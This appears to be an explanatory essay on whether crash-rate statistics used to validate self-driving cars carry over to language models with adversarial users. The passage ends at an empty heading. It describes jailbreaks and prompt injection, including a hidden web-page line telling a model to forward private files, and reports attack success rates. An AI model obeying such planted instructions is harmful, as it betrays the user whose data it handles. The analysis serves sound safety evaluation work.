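# Can the statistical validation of self-driving cars carry over to AI systems with adversarial users?

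## What does a failure rate say, and who supplies the inputs?

Developers can't test a self-driving car's software in every situation it might meet on the road. Instead, they let the cars drive millions of miles, record the crashes and compare the crash rate with that of human drivers, as the robotaxi company Waymo does. The reasoning comes from software reliability engineering, which estimates how often a program will fail in use. Musa and Ackerman (1989) made the basic case for it in *Quantifying Software Validation*. Any program of real size has too many possible inputs to test exhaustively, but a tester who samples them properly can state, with a known level of confidence, how long the program is likely to run without failing.

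Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous quantities of text and reply to written requests, or prompts. Their developers have also started to publish failure rates, but it is unclear whether a chatbot can earn trust as a car does, by building up a good record, because some of the people who write to it want it to fail. They want help that its developer trained it to refuse, or they want to turn somebody else's assistant against its owner, and when one wording does not work they try another. The question is which parts of the driving method still work when some users are trying to cause the failure. Reliability researchers have faced a version of this question before. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) asked whether the mathematics of accidental failure could also describe break-ins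 by intruders.

### Rates, exposure and confidence

A failure occurs when a system does not do what someone required of it, so someone must define the requirement before failures can be counted. Exposure is the amount of use during which failures could have happened. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. The table below compares the two systems and draws on a longer comparison in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026).

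| | Self-driving car | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | A crash, or only a crash with injuries | A reply that breaks a stated rule, such as a ban on harassment |
| Exposure | Miles, hours or trips | Replies, conversations or completed tasks |
| Failure rate | Crashes per million miles | Harmful replies per 100,000 |
| Inputs | Roads, weather, the behaviour of other road users | Prompts, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and web pages |
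| Evidence of failure | Sensor logs, crash reports, expert review | The judgement of human raters or of a second model |

The last row matters because a crash usually leaves physical damage, whereas two careful people can read the same reply and disagree about whether it was harassment.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that family of models, gives a rate of this kind for a chatbot. It forecasts that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns with the largest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would break OpenAI's harassment policy. The rate per conversation would be higher, because a conversation can have many turns. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of incidents by multiplying the failure probability by the expected volume of queries. At the forecast rate, a billion turns would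 include about 86,000 replies that break the policy.

A failure rate can also be used to calculate the probability of a long run with no failures. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a language model's reliability as the probability that it completes its next *n* tasks without failing. If each task fails independently with probability *p*, that probability is $(1-p)^n$. A model that fails on average once in a thousand tasks has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand without a failure. The tasks are not independent, as the formula requires, when a model works through a long job with memory and tools, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it.

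Every measured rate comes from a finite sample, so it needs a confidence bound, a limit that the true rate probably does not exceed. Suppose a tester reads 100,000 replies and finds no failures. The true rate might be zero, but it might also be 0.001%, since a model with that rate would produce no failures in a sample of this size more than a third of the time. The chance of finding no failures in *n* replies is again $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when *p* is roughly $3/n$. The strongest claim the tester can make with 95% confidence is therefore that the rate is below about 0.003%. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives the equivalent result that, at a true rate of about 0.003%, a sample of 100,000 chats has a 95% chance of containing at least one failure.

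When failures do occur, the upper bound on the failure rate is higher than the best estimate. In a worked example by Musa and Ackerman, a program under repair had failed 98 times in about 11 hours of processor time. Their best estimate of its current failure rate was 0.85 an hour, with an upper 95% limit of 1.47.

These bounds account only for chance variation in sampling. If adjacent miles share the same fog, or a thousand replies come from the same few users, the sample holds less information than its size suggests, and the correct bound is wider. More seriously, as Zhao points out, extra observations do not fix a sample that does not resemble the intended use. A tester who drives ten million miles in Arizona can get a very tight bound on the failure rate there, but that bound does not apply to Norway.

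### The rate belongs to the system and its inputs together

A system's failure rate depends on its input distribution, meaning how likely each possible situation or prompt is to reach the system. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile. Suppose a chatbot accepts exactly 1,000 different prompts, always answers 999 of them correctly, and always gives a harmful answer to the remaining one. If all the prompts are equally likely, its failure rate is 0.1%. The same program has a failure rate of 100% for a user who sends only the bad prompt, and zero for a user who never sends it.

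In symbols, let $P(x)$ be the probability that prompt *x* arrives, and let $F(x)$ be 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. The probability of failure on the next prompt is then

$$\sum_x P(x)\,F(x).$$

The developer's work determines *F*, and the users determine *P*. A real language model can answer the same prompt well one time and badly the next, so *F* becomes a probability between 0 and 1, but the form of the sum doesn't change.

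Littlewood and colleagues concluded that, strictly, one can speak only of a system's reliability in a specified environment. Reliability can vary with the environment even when the tasks are ordinary and no user is adversarial. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. Someone who drew nine-tenths of their questions from the first set and the rest from the second would see about 87% success, and someone with the opposite mix about 59%.

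Counting a program's faults is therefore also a poor guide to how often it fails. A classic study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao recounts, found that about a third of the observed faults were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2. An engineer with limited time should fix the five-year fault and leave the others alone, as long as nobody is deliberately looking for the 5,000-year faults.

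An input distribution is stationary if it does not change over the period that a claim covers. According to Musa and Ackerman, the simplest reliability model, in which expected failures grow in proportion to use, holds only while the software and its operational profile stay the same. Neither cars nor chatbots meet this condition perfectly. A robotaxi fleet may move into a city with snow. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists product changes, new tools, world events and the seasons among the reasons last month's chatbot conversations can be a poor guide to next month's. Drift like this is not aimed at the system's weaknesses, and it has a fairly ordinary remedy, which is to measure again with recent data.

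### Four sources of input

Most prompts come from ordinary users, who want the system to work. Their habits change, partly because they learn what a new model is good at and ask for more of it. They adapt to get better answers.

Misusers are people who seek harmful help from a model. Many ask for it directly, for example by requesting working malware or a threatening message to send to a former partner. They base their requests on what they want, not on a study of the model's weak points, so a tester could in principle estimate how often such requests arrive and how often the model complies, as with any other kind of request. This holds only until the model refuses, when some misusers give up or go elsewhere but others start to rephrase, so that their inputs depend on how the model responded.

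Users who rephrase a request to get past a refusal have become jailbreakers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or set it to refuse. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, meaning that the attacker is the system's main user and works through the same text box as everyone else. Jailbreakers are strategic. They choose their actions based on how the system behaves, and they learn something from each reply about what to try next. Some don't experiment themselves but paste in a prompt that a stranger posted online. Such a prompt circulates because it worked on somebody's model, so it is not a random draw from the space of possible prompts.

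The last source is people who never talk to the system. A model that summarises email or browses the web reads text by outsiders, and one of them can hide an instruction in it, for instance a line in a web page that tells the model to forward the reader's private files. This is prompt injection. It is possible because, as NIST explains, language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels, so text that should be mere material can act as a command. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, draw the line by whose intent the attacker defies: a jailbreaker works against the designer of the model, while the author of an injection works against its user. (Usage varies. NIST and OpenAI also write of "direct" prompt injection when users themselves try to override a developer's instructions. From here on, unless qualified in that way, the term means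 the third-party kind.)

Third parties adapt too, though they may have to do so indirectly. Someone who creates a malicious web page may not be able to watch a victim's assistant read it, but can test it using their own account. Littlewood and colleagues already allowed for attackers who learn about a system off-line or by practising on a different one, and attacks on language models often transfer from one model to another.

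So two of the four sources, jailbreakers and people who write injections, search for *F* and then move *P* towards the inputs on which the system fails. The 1993 paper contrasts "deliberately malign attackers" with "merely randomly perverse nature". The extreme case is an adaptive attacker, who observes the defence and changes the attack to suit it. Such an attacker's effect on the statistics needs separate treatment.

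### Three kinds of test

Developers measure these systems in ways that produce similar-looking percentages with quite different meanings.

A static test uses a fixed set of prompts written before the defence under test existed or without regard to it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a static jailbreak test in which attacker models generated adversarial prompts on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics, and OpenAI measured how often each of its models refused. Static tests are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for comparing versions, but their scores depend heavily on where the prompts came from. The two older models did worse on this set, which OpenAI says was expected because the prompts were designed to get past earlier models.

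In an adaptive test, the attacker, who may be a person or a program, uses the system's responses to choose the next attempt. The same document reports such a test, in which attackers probe the model over several turns. OpenAI reports the result for a given number of attempts, *n*, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals achieved, and it means little without *n*. Nasr and colleagues go further and give their attackers large amounts of computing power, because their purpose is to find out whether a defence works at all. They test for the worst case, whereas a failure rate is an average over use.

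Counting failures in a sample of real use is the closest equivalent to counting crashes per mile. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older one, removes the final reply, has the new model write a replacement and counts the bad replies to forecast how often the new model will fail in ordinary use. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 from the rate OpenAI later observed. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one message in 200,000, and presents it as a complement to adversarial testing.

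Zhao compares the two purposes to those of a driving instructor and an examiner. The instructor makes the pupil repeat hard manoeuvres to find and correct weaknesses, while the examiner wants to know how the pupil will do on normal roads. The same evidence can serve both purposes. If testers try difficult cases far more often than they occur in use, they can afterwards weight each result by its true frequency and recover an unbiased failure rate. This requires knowing the true frequency, which testers can look up for heavy rain but not for a jailbreak that no one has invented yet.

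The resulting failure rates can differ widely for a single model, as they do for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its forecast rate of harassment violations in normal use was 0.0086%, but in a set of OpenAI's jailbreak evaluations about cyberattacks, it refused only 59% of requests. Those figures measure different failures, so their ratio means little. A closer comparison comes from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, where the attacker writes as the user, and on 3.77% of its indirect attacks, where the attack is placed in material the model reads. The indirect rate was about 75 times the direct rate with the same attacker and target, though the tasks also differed. Neither rate is the probability of a breach in real use, which would also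 depend on how often and how well real attackers try.

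## How does a driving record show that a car is safe?

A driving record is easiest to interpret when it contains no failures. The limit given earlier for chatbot replies also applies to miles. After *n* miles without a fatal crash, a tester can be 95% confident that the true rate of fatal crashes is below about $3/n$ per mile. This assumes that the rate, $\lambda$, is the same on every mile and that crashes happen independently. The number of crashes then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare, independent events. The chance of seeing none is $e^{-\lambda n}$, which drops to 5% when $\lambda = (\ln 20)/n \approx 3/n$.

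Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Crashes on US roads killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Injuries and reported crashes are more common, so the same claim about them would require much less driving: 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

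Even a car that is safer than the average human driver can easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as that driver has only a 5% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. A car twice as safe has a 22% chance, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance. If a single death occurs, the fleet needs about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim.

Measuring the death rate, rather than just setting an upper limit on it, takes billions of miles because the precision depends on the number of deaths. A count of *x* rare events typically varies by about $\sqrt{x}$, so the relative uncertainty at 95% confidence is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$. To reduce that to 20%, the tester has to observe $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

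Comparing the car with human drivers takes just as long if their death rates are close. If a fleet's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, Kalra and Paddock calculate that it would have to drive 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. For a 5% difference, it would have to drive 215 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that calculations like these rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small counts. The inaccuracy matters little for a count of 96, but it would matter for a record with only three events. The 275-million-mile figure does not use the normal distribution.

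A more common complaint is that the imaginary fleet is too small. In a December 2025 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, since 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND was asking how to show that a car is safe enough before allowing it onto the roads in large numbers. Judging a fleet that is already in mass service is easier. Waymo (2026) reports driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 8.8 billion would still take more than 40 years.

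### Three crashes where humans would have had 58

Waymo's latest results, released in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to the end of June. That is almost exactly RAND's distance for deaths, but Waymo does not compare deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a statistically significant result. Its most serious category is crashes in which someone was seriously injured or killed, according to the police report. Waymo reports 0.01 of these crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 0.21, a reduction of 95%.

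The rounded rate doesn't show how few crashes there were. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and gives a more exact reduction of 94.82%. Human drivers would therefore have had about 58, and Waymo had three. The same arithmetic gives the counts for each city. The last column shows how likely a fleet with the human crash rate would be to do as well as Waymo or better.

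| | Million miles | Serious crashes | Expected at the human rate | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 9.5 | 0.1% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 2 | 33 | Under 0.01% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 10 | Under 0.01% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 1.9 | 15% |
| All | 271.3 | 3 | 58 | Under 0.01% |

With a count of three, the tester needs the exact Poisson interval. Its lower end, 0.62 crashes, is the expected count at which three or more crashes would have a 2.5% chance. Its upper end, 8.77 crashes, is the expected count at which three or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. These correspond to 0.002 and 0.032 crashes per million miles. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the reduction lies between 85% and 99%. One more serious crash would have changed the headline figure from 95% to 93%. The interval is wide, but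 even its upper end is far below the human rate, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the difference.

In a single city, luck can still matter. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. By the $3/n$ rule, the limit in Los Angeles is 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. In Atlanta the limit is 0.35 and the benchmark is 0.22, so the record there does not yet show that Waymo is better than human drivers at avoiding serious crashes. Atlanta does have enough data on crashes with any reported injury, where Waymo's rate is 0.81 per million miles against a benchmark of 6.44.

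Across all five areas, the injury figures imply about 183 crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, a reduction of 82%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found a smaller reduction of 68% in its own study. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars over roughly 50 million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The two percentages need not agree, since they cover different sets of crashes and different mileage.

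The reduction in serious crashes has grown slightly with each recent release, from 92% at about 170 million miles to 94% at 220 million and then 95%. The figures for 220 million miles also imply three serious crashes, against 50 expected, so the last increase came from adding more miles without another serious crash. It does not necessarily mean that the cars drive better than before.

### Comparing the same streets

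The choice of human benchmark can change the result as much as the crash count can. Waymo builds its benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven too little for a comparison. It adjusts for location because a taxi service drives disproportionately in dense districts, where human drivers crash more often.

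The adjustment is a weighted average. If $h_i$ is the human crash rate in district *i*, and $w_i$ is the share of Waymo's miles driven there, the benchmark is

$$\sum_i w_i h_i.$$

Suppose human drivers in some city crash eight times per million miles downtown and twice per million in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.5 crashes per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that does three-quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with 6.5, the average human drivers would have if they drove that mix. If the fleet's own rate is 5, it looks worse than human drivers when compared with 3.5 but better when compared with 6.5. The adjusted average has the same form as the failure probability in the previous section, but it combines the human drivers' chance of failing with Waymo's distribution of situations.

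The actual benchmarks differ a lot between places. For serious crashes, the benchmark is 0.39 per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. A city's benchmark can also change as the service spreads into new districts, and the San Francisco figure was 0.44 in an earlier release.

Human drivers also crash more often late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger, and an empty car has nobody inside to injure. Waymo answers that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other cars, and that its cars' airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed are also down by 82%, so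 empty cars probably explain only a small part of the reduction in injuries.

The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether one counts crashes or crashed vehicles. American police records for 2022 contain 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would understate the human crash rate by about 40%.

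### What has to stay the same

All these calculations treat past miles as a sample of the miles the claim covers. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, describe driving for miles as random sampling from the operational profile. Strigini says RAND's version depends on "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used", which for a car includes its environment and the pattern of driving. He agrees with critics that this assumption is normally false, but still thinks the calculation is useful, because a claim that the evidence cannot support even under ideal conditions is certainly too optimistic.

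A self-driving system changes with every software update, while the population of human drivers changes only gradually. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026), which studies how insurers should price robotaxi risk, calls each release a discontinuous change in the insured risk. Waymo's headline figures combine all its software versions. The company argues that most of the miles are recent because its fleet has grown so much, and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part.

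If each software version were judged only on its own record, it would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that its serious-crash rate is below Waymo's human benchmark. The whole fleet drives that far in about three and a half weeks. Showing the same for deaths, using RAND's rate, would take 16 months. If the software changes substantially more often than that, no version will drive enough miles to support a claim about deaths by this method alone. Waymo decides whether a release is ready through separate tests and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that process.

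The environment also changes. According to Jang, the risks in a new city follow a different distribution from those in the existing ones. About 89% of Waymo's miles come from Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, and none of its current cities gets much snow. Waymo plans to launch in London and Munich.

Some evidence suggests that the record carries over to new places. The human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate varies only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. The percentage reduction from the human benchmark carries over less well, since it is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate would therefore probably be a better starting point than its percentage reduction for predicting results in a sixth American city, though neither would be much of a guide to results in Munich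 in January.

The Poisson formula also requires crashes to be close to independent. All cars with the same release share its faults, so one bad update could cause a cluster of crashes in the same week, as could people who deliberately interfere with robotaxis. Such clustering makes the true interval wider than the formula suggests, as it does for miles driven in the same fog. Zhao and colleagues accept that crashes may not be independent or occur at a constant rate in practice, but consider the models a useful approximation.

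Finally, the crash reports have to be complete. American robotaxi companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, NHTSA, but human drivers have no equivalent duty. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 60% of human crashes with only property damage and 32% of those with injuries. Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to account for the missing 32%. Without that correction, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.6, and Waymo's advantage from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for serious crashes, where late police reports are a bigger concern. It marks a case as "unknown" if the report has not arrived by publication, so the count of three could rise later.

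A change in reporting rules can make a comparison impossible. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring reports of some minor crashes but kept the requirement when only one vehicle was involved or the robotaxi hit something. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that no human data follow the same rule, so the company dropped its comparison with human drivers for crashes with any property damage. Companies must still report crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, so the change does not affect the main figures.

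In practice, nobody judges a car's safety by its mileage alone. Strigini and his colleagues ask how much a period of safe driving should add to the confidence engineers already have from the car's design and earlier tests. He and Littlewood had asked the same question about airliners in 1993. The flying done before certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence engineers already had that the chance of an accident was as low as one in a billion per hour. More extreme safety claims need more support from evidence other than the record.

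### Making rare dangers common

Simulation can provide some of that support, provided that it doesn't just reproduce billions of uneventful miles. Accelerated testing avoids this by oversampling dangerous situations and reweighting the results, as an examiner can do with any set of difficult cases. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) sets out the procedure. The engineers begin with the natural distribution $p(x)$, the probability of each situation *x* in ordinary traffic. They choose a harsher distribution $q(x)$, draw *N* test situations from it and record whether the car crashes in each, with $I(x)$ equal to 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. Each crash then counts in proportion to how common its situation really is:

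$$\text{estimated crash rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Suppose a car in the next lane cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the software under test crashes in a tenth of these cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is then one per 100,000 trips. A simulator that includes a cut-in on half of all trips would produce about 50 crashes in 1,000 trips. Each crash gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the 50 crashes add up to 0.01. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash per 100,000. An unmodified simulator would probably have produced no crashes in 1,000 trips.

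Real traffic involves many vehicles making decisions every second, and the method becomes extremely inefficient if engineers distort all those decisions at once. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that changes only a few of them. Recordings of human driving from two University of Michigan programmes were used to estimate how often drivers brake, accelerate or change lane in a given situation. At each step, the simulator scores every possible manoeuvre by nearby cars, multiplying its natural frequency by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test. At a critical moment, it picks the car with the highest total score and makes that car's dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the others continue to drive naturally.

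In tests of one driving model, the simulator altered only about 1.5% of nearby manoeuvres, but the model crashed in 4.6% of the 400-metre tests. After weighting, the estimate was one crash per 1.54 million miles, so the raw crash rate was nearly 300,000 times the estimated rate for normal driving. To reach the same precision, Feng and colleagues needed about 23,000 modified tests or 141 million natural ones, roughly 6,000 times as many. For a second model, the ratio was about 500. The weighted rates also matched those from natural simulation for each of five types of crash.

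Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025), at the same university, later extended the method to pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones in *TeraSim*. They estimated that it could reduce the testing needed by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. From about 6,000 test runs, they estimated that Autoware, an open-source driving system, would crash 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times as often as a human driver. They gave the software perfect information about the objects around it, so the result reflects how it plans its movements and excludes errors by its cameras and other sensors. The tests also showed how particular crashes happen. In one, Autoware stopped for a car that had cut in, moved off again too slowly and was hit from behind.

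The weights come from the natural distribution, so any error in that distribution carries into the estimate. If dangerous cut-ins actually happen on one trip in 1,000, the estimate in the earlier example is ten times too low, and running more simulations will only make the wrong answer more precise. The estimate also can't cover manoeuvres that are missing from the data. Feng and colleagues used recordings made on highways in daylight on dry roads, and any manoeuvre that never appears in them gets a score of zero, so their simulator never runs it. More recordings, made at night or in the rain, would fill many of these gaps. The recorded drivers were just trying to get somewhere, and they had no reason to cut in more often even if a simulator found that the software handled cut-ins badly.

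## Does road traffic contain adversaries too?

People sometimes try to make robotaxis fail, or at least stop. In July 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised Waymo and Cruise cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, a kind of obstruction that crash rates do not count. The activists' group, Safe Street Rebel, opposed a plan to let both companies expand and told supporters to pick empty cars. Cruise said the cones had little effect on its fleet but could cause congestion (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*).

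A car that won't move while somebody stands in front of it also lets an attacker trap its passengers. In January 2026, a man in San Francisco punched the windows of a Waymo and screamed at the three people inside for "giving money to a robot". Waymo's support staff told the passengers to stay in the car, according to the local news site SFist, which relayed the story from The New York Times. After six minutes, the man stepped far enough away for the car to drive off. In Los Angeles, five people on e-bikes surrounded another Waymo and tried to open its doors. In 2024, The Washington Post's *Users of robot taxis in San Francisco targeted* had collected accounts from four passengers, including a woman whose car stood still while a man in front of it made advances to her. Waymo told the newspaper that such incidents are "extremely rare". None of these accounts mentions a crash, but the passengers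 suffered delay, fear and in some cases a threat of violence.

Arson does more damage. It can destroy a car and endanger bystanders, but it isn't a crash either. In February 2024, someone burned a Waymo on a crowded street in San Francisco's Chinatown. During protests against immigration enforcement in Los Angeles in June 2025, people sprayed graffiti on Waymos and set fire to some of them.

The most ambitious case involved no contact with the cars. Riley Walz, a San Francisco prankster, got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same time. Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco 'tech prankster' got 50 Waymos ordered*, calls the result a "pileup" but mentions no collision. Waymo stopped offering rides in the immediate area until the next morning, so the harm was a local loss of service, which also affected people who had no part in the prank.

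### Stepping in front of a car that always stops

Most people who take advantage of a cautious car probably just want to cross the road. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses their choice as a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Pedestrians usually lose this game to cars, even where they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them much more than the driver and they can't be sure the driver is sober or paying attention.

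Suppose that crossing now rather than waiting is worth *b* to a pedestrian, that being hit would cost *c*, and that the car fails to stop with probability *q*. Crossing is worthwhile if

$$b > qc.$$

If crossing now saves ten seconds, and the pedestrian would give up ten million seconds (about four months) to avoid being hit, they should cross only when *q* is below one in a million. Few people would trust an unknown human driver to be that reliable. But if a self-driving car always stops, *q* is close to zero and crossing makes sense whenever it saves any time.

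The pedestrian in this example acts strategically but doesn't wish anyone harm. The car's behaviour has changed the situations it meets, so its input distribution depends partly on its design. This is a problem for the simulators described earlier, which take their natural distribution from recordings of people dealing with human drivers. Pedestrians who had learned to trust robotaxis would step out more often than the people in those recordings.

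Millard-Ball expected this to cause delays rather than more crashes. He compares the passenger's experience to driving down "a street filled with unaccompanied five-year-old children", as quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*. His argument holds only if the car has enough distance to brake, as he noted in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), and if pedestrians can tell which cars drive themselves. According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, he thought pedestrians would be unable to tell at first, while self-driving cars were still a minority. Waymo's conspicuous roof sensors have made its cars easier to identify than he expected.

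Surveys give the argument some support. *Wait or cross?* (2026), a study of how pedestrians respond to convoys of automated trucks, summarises an Australian survey of 493 people. They were more willing to make a risky crossing in front of an automated car than a human-driven one, and thought doing so was less dangerous. In a Chinese survey of 589 people, those who trusted automated cars more were more willing to cross in front of them. Both surveys measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a real car is approaching.

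*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) describes an experiment with a real vehicle. The small car repeatedly chose between full and half speed. It became more likely to slow down as a pedestrian got closer, but was never certain to do so, because a car that always gives way can end up making no progress. Each of 27 volunteers crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the car moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take small steps, and an operator on board could cut the power.

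When the two were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. That figure is a poor guide to real streets, because the experimenter moved the car's starting point after each crossing to keep the contest close. The operator's three emergency stops are more informative. The volunteers involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator, and would have been less aggressive without someone ready to stop the car. Three stops are not many, but this is the behaviour that Millard-Ball's argument predicts.

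Soni and Fox also estimated how much the pedestrians wanted to avoid a clash. Their model fitted best when a clash was as bad for a pedestrian as a three-second delay, whereas Soni and Fox would expect people to consider a real collision as bad as a delay of something like millions of seconds. They suggest that the volunteers were mainly avoiding an uncomfortably close approach. The car was slow and an operator was ready to stop it, so the pedestrians had little reason to fear anything worse.

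On public roads, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Carscoops' *PSA* (2026) describes a video from September 2026 in which a man hides behind a pole, jumps out in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, and then tries it again further along the street. The car stops each time, but a Jeep behind it gets stuck and has to change lanes. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* reports that drivers exploit robotaxis too. These reports show that the behaviour exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens per million miles.

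Waymo's cars have also become less predictable. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes them changing lanes more assertively in San Francisco. Even before that, they did not always yield to pedestrians. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that a journalist recorded more than a dozen of them driving past as he tried to use a marked crossing. Pedestrians have less to exploit when they can't be sure that a car will stop, although some may learn this only by stepping in front of one that doesn't.

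### Why the crash figures are still usable

Most of the people in these cases wanted the car to stop, and it did. They exploited its excessive caution, which tends to cause delays rather than crashes. A car that waits six minutes for an attacker to leave has badly failed its passenger, but the wait doesn't add to the crash rate.

If somebody does provoke a crash, it enters the record along with all the others, because the duty to report depends on the injury or damage and not on anyone's motive. Waymo's low crash rates therefore already include whatever sabotage has taken place. Deliberate attacks do not appear to be a major cause of its crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that the company reported between August 2025 and March 2026, and attributed the great majority to mistakes by human drivers. (That review used a broader definition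 of "serious" than the category in which Waymo has had only three crashes.)

The record can be used to predict future crashes only if sabotage stays about as rare as it has been. Several limits help keep it rare. An attacker on the street has to be near the car, and anyone who tries to cause a crash by jumping in front of it may be the first person hurt. The car's cameras record what happens, and Waymo told The Washington Post that it answers lawful requests from investigators and takes legal action when appropriate. Attackers also have little to gain beyond amusement, a protest or a few seconds saved.

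The law restrains some of this conduct more than the rest. Smashing a window is a crime, but several American cities and states, including California, have decriminalised jaywalking, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*. The essay argues that fear of being hit used to restrain pedestrians, and that cautious cars remove that fear. The law therefore does least to restrain people who walk out in front of a robotaxi, who are also the least likely to want a crash.

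Finally, a person on the street can usually interfere with only one car at a time. Attackers would have to cause about 55 serious crashes to erase Waymo's advantage over human drivers. Someone on foot would have to succeed about 55 times, on camera, without getting hurt or arrested.

### What a remote attack would change

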